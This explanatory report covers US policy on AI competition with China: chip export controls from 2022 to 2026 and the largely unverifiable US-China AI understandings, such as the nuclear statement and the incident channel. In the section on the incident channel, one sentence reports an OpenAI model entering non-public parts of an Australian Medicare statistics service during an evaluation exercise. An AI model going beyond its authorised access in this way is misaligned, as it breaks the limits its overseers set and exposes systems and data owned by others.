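# US Government Policy on AI Competition with China and Verified Agreements

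## What is a verified agreement, and why did Washington turn to export controls first?

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of AI chips, the processors used to train and run AI models. It does this through export controls, which forbid the sale of listed goods to certain places or buyers without a government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. American and Chinese officials have also occasionally discussed dangers that AI might pose to both countries, starting with a meeting in Geneva in May 2024.

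The US government can try to hold back China's AI through its own rules, agree with Beijing on limits that bind both sides, or attempt both, though each may complicate the other. Under President Biden, it put most of its effort into its own rules.

### What counts as a verified agreement

A verified agreement is an agreement between governments that gives each side an agreed way to check whether the other is complying. It also needs a stated obligation and a consequence for breach. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 had all three. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and each sent inspectors to the other's missile sites. Either could withdraw on six months' notice, and the United States did so in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a missile the treaty banned.

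A joint statement is much weaker than a verified agreement. Both governments announce a position, but neither takes on a legal obligation or gains a way to check the other's compliance. If one side ignores the statement, the other can complain.

Export controls are harder to classify because they do have an obligation, a check and a penalty. But the obligation falls on sellers, and US law supplies the penalty. BIS does the checking, and its officers can visit a buyer in China only with the Chinese government's consent. Beijing has promised nothing, so it can build its own chips and train whatever it likes on the chips it already has without violating a commitment. It also learns nothing from the controls about what American laboratories are doing.

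### Why chips became the lever

Building an advanced AI model takes ideas, data, skilled people and a very large number of chips. Ideas are hard to keep from spreading. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the last major chip rule of the Biden administration, notes that developers often publish the basic designs of their models and that rivals can reverse-engineer others. Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects and few companies can make good ones. Nvidia and AMD, both American, design most of the AI chips sold outside China. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all of them with machines from a handful of American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers. The software used to design the chips is mostly American.

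So the typical AI chip never passes through the United States on its way to a customer in Asia, and an ordinary export rule would miss it. BIS dealt with this through what it calls a foreign direct product rule. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip made abroad falls under US law if it meets three conditions:

- It is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or it comes from a plant where a major component is itself such a product.
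- It exceeds a set level of performance.
- The seller knows that it is going to China, or into equipment that is going there.

Since practically every advanced chip factory uses American tools, the first condition is almost always true.

Officials justified the rule by writing that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and run mass surveillance. Their other reason, which also matters for any later agreement, was that forbidden uses had become much harder to spot because of China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which breaks down the barriers between civilian research and the defence industry. Earlier controls generally applied only when a seller knew that a buyer had a forbidden use in mind. American officials restricted who could have the chips because they could not tell what a buyer would do with them.

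Washington also wanted to act quickly. The Bureau of Industry and Security put the first rule into force without a prior comment period. It later explained in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile parts and buy key manufacturing equipment. Any treaty would have taken longer than that, and in 2022 no government had a working method for counting another country's AI chips.

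On 16 September 2022, three weeks before the first rule, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, set out a broader aim. *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies Project* (Sullivan, 2022) described the old policy as a "sliding scale" on which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. For technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". He also argued that the sanctions on Russia had shown that export controls could harm adversaries and weaken their forces over time, as well as serve as a preventative tool.

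This goal is broader than keeping chips out of weapons programmes and harder to combine with a negotiated limit. A government that wants the biggest lead it can get has little reason to limit its own AI, and the other side has little reason to accept a limit that locks in that lead. BIS saw no contradiction. When a member of the public urged more cooperation with China to reduce the risk of war, BIS replied that the government already worked with Beijing to reduce tensions and would act where Chinese policy threatened US security. It also described the chip controls as consistent with Sullivan's policy.

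### The Biden rules, 2022 to January 2025

The first restrictions came in late August 2022, when the government notified Nvidia and AMD by letter that they would need licences to ship certain chips to China, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini recounts in *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer-Related Export Controls and End-Use Controls*. The general rule followed on 7 October.

Under that rule, a chip needed a licence for China if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. In an example from BIS, a chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800. Officials would review most applications under a presumption of denial, but would consider those for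 some American- or allied-owned plants in China case by case. The rule also tightened controls on 28 Chinese organisations, including seven national supercomputing centres, and restricted the equipment and American expertise that Chinese factories needed to make advanced chips.

Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI, shows how the thresholds worked. It performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992. With that score and links that run at 600 gigabytes per second, it needed a licence. Nvidia responded with the A800, a version for the Chinese market with the same score but links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. The A800 was legal to sell and nearly as good for many purposes.

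BIS closed that gap in October 2023 with an update that a senior official told reporters was "really focused" on closing loopholes, according to Export Compliance Daily. BIS dropped link speed as a test, as the National Law Review also noted, and kept the processing score but renamed it total processing performance. It also added a measure called performance density, which is the score divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres (counting only the parts made with modern transistor designs). Without that measure, BIS reasoned, a buyer could get the same computing power by combining a larger number of small chips.

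The strictest tier covered data-centre chips that scored 4,800 or more, or 1,600 or more with a density of at least 5.92. A second, lower tier covered chips that scored from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6, or 1,600 or more with a density of at least 3.2. Sellers could ship second-tier chips to China after notifying BIS and giving it a chance to object. Nvidia then designed the H20, which fell just outside both tiers.

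| Nvidia chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB per second) | Density | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No licence | Licence needed |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No licence | No licence |

The H20 scored 32 points below the 2,400 threshold. Any fixed threshold encourages companies to design chips that fall just under it, and an agreement that limited chips by their performance would face the same problem.

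The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to dozens more countries, including the Gulf states and Vietnam, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated. BIS had learned that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China. The rule did not settle how to treat remote access, meaning the use of chips in another country's data centre over the internet. BIS asked cloud companies for ideas on this, including rules that would require them to identify their customers.

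On 2 December 2024 BIS restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor and feeds it data. Sellers needed a licence if the HBM moved more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of its area. The rule applied to memory sold separately, so it did not cover the memory already inside an H20. BIS also restricted 24 more types of chipmaking equipment and added 140 organisations to its list of restricted buyers. It wanted to stop Huawei and other Chinese firms from building substitutes for the chips they could no longer buy.

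The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, went much further. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from a Washington think tank, contrasts it with the earlier "simple line drawn around China". BIS now required a licence to send advanced chips to any country in the world. It did the same for the weights of the most capable closed models, those trained with 10^26 operations or more. (Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them has the model.) How easily a buyer could get chips depended on the country:

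- **Tier 1** held the United States and 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, which could import chips with few restrictions.
- **Tier 2** held everyone else outside Tier 3, about 120 countries by the count of Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*.
- **Tier 3** held China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and others, for which the presumption of denial remained.

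Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* reports that each Tier 2 country had a quota of chips with a combined score of 790 million through 2027, or roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100s. Data-centre operators could exceed the quota if they accepted security conditions. Of all the Biden rules, this came closest to a bargain, since a foreign buyer gained something by taking on obligations that BIS could check. But BIS offered that bargain to companies in countries it more or less trusted, and China had no way to earn better terms. Compliance was due to begin on 15 May 2025, but shortly before then the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

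### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Critics have argued from the start that the controls give Chinese chipmakers a protected market. They say Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei, which will use the money to improve. One public commenter told BIS that the first rule had already significantly boosted China's own suppliers of chipmaking materials. BIS conceded that Chinese firms might get an opportunity to fill the gap, but said it had targeted "key gateway items" that China needed and did not make.

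The critics have decent evidence. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a model with one trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese-made processors. Cunningham examines this and several similar claims from 2026 in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute*, by the research group Epoch AI, finds that Chinese hardware is closing the gap on paper. But Epoch expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. The controls therefore hurt Chinese developers, but they also push customers to Huawei who would not have chosen it.

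The reply is that Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still have less than half of Nvidia's output. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, so a power shortage does not explain the gap.

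The record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a site with 7% of the record is a little over two years behind the largest. This gives only a rough idea of how far behind a country is, because it is based on one site.

Projections for the next two years are less one-sided. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to shrink from 73 times Huawei's supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, as Chinese memory factories expand. But it also expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times over the same period. Together, these estimates imply that the computing power Huawei produces would rise from around 0.5% of Nvidia's to around 1%.

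On this evidence, the critics seem right that the incentive exists, but they seem to have overstated its size so far. It is also unclear how much of China's effort the controls caused, since Beijing was investing heavily in its chip industry well before 2022. Selling China more chips would not obviously help either. Nvidia's H200 has more than six times the H20's processing score, and the Council on Foreign Relations estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

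Even slow growth in Chinese chip production weakens American control over China's computing power, an effect that the comparisons with Nvidia leave out. American rules apply to chips that depend on American technology, and an American chip designer can build a location check only into its own products. As Huawei's share of China's computing power rises, the rules and location checks cover less of that power.

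## How does the Trump administration try to stay ahead of China in AI?

Donald Trump's second administration still aims to stay ahead of China but has changed its method several times. It dropped Biden's worldwide licensing system, banned one Nvidia chip and then allowed it, and approved sales of a much stronger one. In November 2026 it tightened the rules again for Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries.

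### The AI Action Plan

The White House set out its strategy on 23 July 2025 in *America's AI Action Plan*. The plan has three pillars: faster innovation, more infrastructure (mainly data centres, chip factories and electricity), and American leadership in international diplomacy and security. *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) describes the plan's focus as American supremacy in a race with China. The plan lists actions for federal agencies to take and places no obligation on companies or foreign governments.

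Most of the material on China is in the third pillar. The White House wants to export the whole American "stack" (chips, models, software, applications and technical standards) to any country willing to join an American AI alliance. It expects countries that cannot buy American AI to buy Chinese AI instead. Biden's Diffusion Rule had rationed chips to most of those countries.

The plan asks the Commerce Department to work with intelligence agencies against diversion, the illegal movement of controlled chips from an approved buyer or country to a forbidden one. It recommends more checks on buyers in high-risk countries, especially where BIS has no resident officer, and suggests exploring ways to confirm where chips are. It would also extend controls from the main chipmaking machines to their components, many of which existing rules do not cover. The White House suggests using tariffs and the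 foreign direct product rule to press allies that sell China what American firms cannot.

Governments have proposed rules for AI in the United Nations, the OECD, the G7, the International Telecommunication Union and other international bodies. The White House complains that too many of these proposals are burdensome or vague, and that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It wants American diplomats to push for rules that favour innovation and to counter authoritarian influence.

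The plan proposes neither an agreement with China nor mutual limits. The only checks it includes are ones the United States would carry out on American technology.

### The H20 ban and its reversal

The administration's first moves on chips tightened one export control and loosened another. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to export the H20, a chip designed to fall just under Biden's thresholds, to China. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion for chips and materials it could no longer use. In May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, but it did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026.

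The H20 ban lasted three months. Officials then assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a trade deal in which China would supply rare-earth magnets. So the government bargained with a chip control, but got a concession unrelated to how China develops AI.

In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from selling the H20 and a comparable AMD chip in China. The arrangement was legally questionable because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and export-control law forbids fees for licence applications. It also did not improve security, since the payments gave officials no information about who used the chips or for what.

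Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

### The H200 licences

In December 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping, Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. He excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips, and some members of Congress want to limit Blackwell sales by law. BIS published the terms in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January. It moved applications from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review if they met several conditions:

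- **Performance:** The chip must have a processing score below 21,000 and memory that moves less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 scores about 15,800 and moves 4,800. AMD's MI325X, at about 20,900 and 6,000, only just qualifies.
- **Volume:** Shipments of a product to China and Macau cannot exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States.
- **Supply:** The seller must certify that the exports will not delay American orders or use factory capacity that American customers need.
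- **Testing:** An independent American laboratory must confirm the chips' specifications before they leave the United States. It can test a sample from each batch.
- **Remote users:** The buyer must screen its customers, and the application must list remote users from China and seven other places.

The testing condition forces chips made in Taiwan to pass through the United States on their way to China, which lets the government charge a 25% import tariff on them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) describes the tariff as part of the arrangement. An import tariff also avoids the constitutional ban on taxing exports.

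These conditions are easier to check before delivery than after. A laboratory can confirm that a chip is an H200, and BIS can ask Nvidia for its American sales figures. Once the chip is in a Chinese data centre, BIS depends on the buyer's screening and on visits that Beijing has to approve.

BIS issued the chip licensing rule on its own authority, although AsiaOne calls it a licensing agreement "negotiated by Washington and Beijing". Like the Biden rules, it does not bind Beijing. Either government can end the trade without breaking a promise, because BIS can refuse a licence and Beijing can refuse the chips.

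### How many chips reached China?

PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) cites a House Foreign Affairs Committee report that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million chips to Chinese-linked companies across 21 applications. By 11 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had approved 879,868, or about a quarter. The approvals included 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon has identified all four as having ties to the Chinese military.

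The US approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in the six months from December 2025, according to AsiaOne (*US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, 2026). Accounts differ on how carefully BIS reviewed the sales. Three people told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). Nvidia says the process took more than half a year and came with strict conditions.

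In July 2026, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia H200 chips had arrived in China, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. AsiaOne, citing Reuters, reports that by November several large Chinese internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 more were held in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

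The estimate of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If that revenue came from 600,000 chips, each would have sold for $4,000, a small fraction of the price of an H200. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of the chips as sales, or the estimate may be too high.

On 17 November 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

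### The argument over sales

The administration's main argument for selling chips to China is that it keeps Chinese firms dependent on American technology. Developers who write their software for Nvidia chips find it hard to switch, and Nvidia's sales also take revenue from Huawei. Lutnick said in July 2025 that the aim was to sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology, while withholding the best chips. Nvidia has made a similar argument.

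Critics reply that selling computing power to China shrinks the American lead because it is what China lacks most. The approved chips would provide at least as much processing power as 5.8 million H20s. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that the 3.4 million chips Nvidia and AMD asked to sell would exceed China's own production for years. The volume condition limits these sales only loosely. If all the chips BIS approved were shipped, Nvidia and AMD would need to have shipped about 1.76 million of the same products to American customers, but the rule doesn't cap total sales to China if American sales keep rising.

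The bigger problem with the dependence argument is that the Chinese government understands it too. Beijing held back sales of both the H20 and the H200, in the second case while Chinese companies were short of computing power. Chinese developers may well prefer Nvidia, but their government decides how dependent they become. In the administration's defence, the sales have not shrunk the US lead much either, but that is largely because Beijing turned the chips away, and a future Chinese government could easily decide to take them.

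### Copying American models

Chip controls also do little to stop Chinese companies from learning from American models. In April 2026 a White House memo accused Chinese entities of copying US models on an industrial scale. The usual method is distillation, in which a developer sends a model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The developer needs access to the original model but not to its weights, and can save a great deal of research and computing.

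American companies had made similar accusations before the memo. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. A company can detect some of this from patterns in its own traffic. It is much harder to establish afterwards how much the answers contributed to a rival's model, so a promise by Beijing to stop distillation would be difficult to verify.

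### Megaspeed and the remote-access gap

A Chinese company could also rent American computing power. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to January 2009, when BIS concluded that export controls did not cover providing computing power through the cloud. BIS reaffirmed that view in 2014. So a company in Shanghai that could not import a Blackwell chip could legally use one in Malaysia over the internet.

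The Trump administration had meanwhile opened a second gap in export controls by deciding not to enforce the Diffusion Rule, which left unclear whether sellers still needed licences to ship chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 saying that they did. By then the gap had existed for about a year, and NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026) reports that it was unclear how many chips had been shipped through it. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had.

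Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, made both problems politically urgent. Chinese firms rented its computing power, and US authorities had been investigating since 2024 whether it had also diverted Nvidia chips to China. The case became a public controversy in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had not yet put Megaspeed on the Entity List, its list of restricted buyers, and asked whether Nvidia had known its customer. *Scoop* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) cites sources who say Trump had approved curbs on chip sales three times and Lutnick had stalled them.

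Within days, BIS issued a new rule, which *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the first policy response to the controversy. BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which suggests that the White House no longer trusted the Commerce Department to act alone.

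On 23 November, BIS added Megaspeed and six linked companies to the Entity List. Sellers now need a licence to send them anything that US export rules cover, and BIS will apply a presumption of denial. The Straits Times' *US blacklists S'pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) notes that these were the first additions since October 2025. The administration had held off listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. BIS based the listings on a "significant risk" of diversion, and Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that it did not say diversion had occurred. Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls.

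### What the November 2026 rule requires

Accounts of the rule give different dates because BIS released it in stages. The press release is dated 15 November, and BIS filed the text for public inspection on 16 November. The Federal Register scheduled publication for 19 November, and the rule took effect that day, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms.

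The rule does not restrict remote access directly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) instead restricts the supply of chips to data centres that provide it:

1. **Find out who will use the chips.** Sellers and data centres must investigate their customers, including indirect Chinese ownership. The rule applies to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
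2. **Add up the computing power.** A licence is necessary if the seller knows that a data centre will provide these companies with chips whose combined processing score exceeds 12 million. That is about 760 H200s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one.
3. **Apply for a licence.** BIS will review applications case by case. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts or products to show people, are exempt.
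4. **Check again if the use changes.** A data centre that starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold after it has bought its chips also needs a licence. Those that already did so before 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions".

A separate part of the rule covers Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any buyer in these countries, even one without Chinese customers. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. The commerce secretary can add countries, and BIS says it may use import restrictions or tighter chip controls to punish governments that tolerate evasion.

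BIS also made it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips manufactured abroad. It formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, which ended the licence requirement for the weights of the most capable closed models.

The threshold is low. Leading developers train models on tens of thousands of chips or more, so 760 H200s would be of limited use to a Chinese company. It could try to rent a smaller number from each of several unconnected operators, but training one large model that way would be slow and awkward.

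Compliance will be harder to check than for physical exports, which leave customs records, because a data centre in Johor can change customers without moving any chips. BIS has to rely on what operators find out about their customers and are willing to report, and a Chinese company can hide its ownership by renting through an intermediary. Bessent said on 20 November that remote access "has been curtailed", but the rule was then one day old and existing providers still had almost three months to apply for licences.

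## What have the two governments agreed about AI, and can any of it be checked?

Between May 2024 and November 2026, the two governments held one round of AI talks under Biden, announced a shared position on nuclear weapons, and discussed AI at three summits between Trump and Xi Jinping. None of this produced a verified agreement. Most of the results amount to promises to keep talking, and in two of these five cases only one government has formally announced the result.

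### Geneva, May 2024

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for their governments' first formal talks on AI. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Chinese foreign ministry's North America department led the Chinese delegation, with support from the agencies that usually negotiate on AI.

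Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary, writes that the two delegations wanted to talk about different things. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks of AI, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls.

Afterwards the United States called the talks "candid and constructive", and China called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". The United States said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and China said it had objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. China also wanted the United Nations to take the central role in writing global rules for AI, but the United States did not endorse this. The talks ended without a joint statement or a shared project.

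The two governments later agreed to hold a second round of talks, but it did not happen before Biden left office. Singer's account suggests this was because neither side wanted to discuss what the other was offering to discuss. Trump's officials showed little interest in reviving the talks, and until 2026 most of the two governments' dealings on AI concerned chips.

### The nuclear statement, November 2024

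Biden and Xi last met as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024. The White House announced that they had affirmed the need for humans to control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Geopolitechs describes this as the first time the two countries' leaders had confirmed that AI should not decide on a nuclear strike by itself.

This is the clearest commitment of the five, and it would be extremely hard to check. A launch decision passes through several stages. Sensors detect a possible attack, analysts judge whether it is real, a leader decides, and a coded order goes out to crews who confirm that it is genuine. To establish that humans control the decision, an inspector would have to see:

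1. every route by which an order can reach a missile, submarine or bomber, including the backups for a war in which the leaders are dead
2. the software along each route, to confirm that no program can issue or approve an order by itself
3. what the leader sees and how long the leader has to decide, since a person who has two minutes to accept a computer's recommendation may control very little
4. all of it again after each software update

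Neither government would readily show an inspector any of this. An enemy could use a list of the backup routes to decide which ones to cut first, and details of how crews confirm an order could help someone block or forge one. China probably has more to fear from disclosure because its arsenal is smaller. Even with full access, an inspector could not rule out a second system elsewhere.

The Soviet Union built something like this, a system called Perimeter that entered service in 1985. It could send launch orders to the country's missiles if an attack destroyed the leadership. Bruce Blair, an American nuclear analyst, described it publicly in 1993. By then American inspectors had been visiting Soviet and Russian missile sites for five years under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but they were there to count missiles, which reveals nothing about who or what can order a launch.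 It is also debatable whether Perimeter would have broken the Lima statement, because a few officers in a bunker would reportedly have made the final decision.

Both governments may still abide by the statement. No government wants software to start a nuclear war, and the United States had already adopted the same position in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. Each side can therefore expect the other to comply out of self-interest. But for the same reason, the statement is weak evidence that either government would accept a limit it doesn't want.

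### Beijing, May 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in mid-May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit covers aircraft, beef, soybeans, rare earths and two new bodies, a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, but does not mention AI. Two days after its release, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, told reporters that the leaders had agreed to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI.

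American officials partly confirmed this in interviews, which Geopolitechs quotes. Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep advanced models away from "non-state actors". Trump told Fox News that they had talked about guardrails, but it was "a little hard" to agree on any while competing. Stan (2026) points out in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the two countries signed nothing on AI.

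### Washington, September 2026

The September summit produced more, and officials did most of the work beforehand. On 20 September, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He said he wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the world's two leading AI powers (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Chinese officials did not say at the time whether they would accept.

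Greer told reporters that the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, which Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen. This avoided a repeat of Geneva, because Chinese negotiators could not tie progress on AI incidents to chips. But the separation is not very secure. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry describing the meeting as the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism". So the same people discuss AI incidents, tariffs and rare earths, and they could bring chips back in whenever both sides saw a deal worth making.

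Xi visited the White House on 24 September. That morning Trump posted that superintelligence, the administration's name for advanced AI, would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is". He said China agreed and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the US Justice Department. Hours later Xi stood beside him and called for AI that is "always under human control". Roytburg (2026) observes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that this statement let Beijing present itself as the responsible party. Xi was also asking for looser chip controls that week.

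Both governments published the results on 26 September, and their accounts mostly match. They agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up an incident channel, a direct line for warnings about serious AI incidents. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists these AI commitments as item seven of eight. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

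The two governments use different names for the technology. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). The Chinese ministry's list includes a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The difference could matter if the channel ever needs a definition. "Superintelligence" usually means AI far beyond human ability, so a government could argue that the channel doesn't cover an accident with an ordinary model.

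### What would the incident channel carry?

Nobody has said publicly what counts as an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Seven weeks later, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the governments had not said who would staff the channel or what either should do after an alert.

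In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. If an OpenAI model entered a Chinese government database in the same way, it is unclear whether Washington would have to warn Beijing, or how quickly. Washington would probably depend on OpenAI to learn of the incident in the first place.

Each government can tell whether the channel exists and whether anyone answers it, but if the other side reports nothing, it cannot tell whether nothing has happened or the other side is hiding something. No rule requires either government to report an incident, so one that later discovered an unreported incident could complain but could not say the other had broken a rule by not reporting it.

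The day before Xi's visit to the White House, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a different order to the UN Security Council. According to Roytburg, he wanted countries to begin with small agreements that everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and then build a global alert system. The United States and China have started with the alert system, which is the easiest part because neither has to give anything up.

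### Bessent's case for dialogue and Trump's reluctance

Bessent made the administration's fullest argument for talks on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. According to a Reuters report, *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. EconoTimes notes that China's summary of the September agreement listed neither subject. Bessent also warned that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China.

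Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Bessent's offer of a phone line and an exchange of testing methods was compatible with that, because neither would slow down an American laboratory. A limit on how large a model either country could train, or on what its armed forces could do with one, would affect the lead, but Bessent did not propose any such limit in the speech.

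### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen, three days after the United States announced its new rule on remote access to chips. American officials made two claims about AI afterwards.

Bessent made the larger claim on CNBC the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that a human should take part in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Later in the interview he restated this as a rule that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

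If taken literally, a requirement for human involvement in "any" military decision would cover a drone that picks its own target or a ship's automatic defence against missiles. That would be stricter than the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not ban such weapons. A requirement covering only "major" operations would not apply to most of these systems, and it is hard to imagine either country launching a major operation without a human involved.

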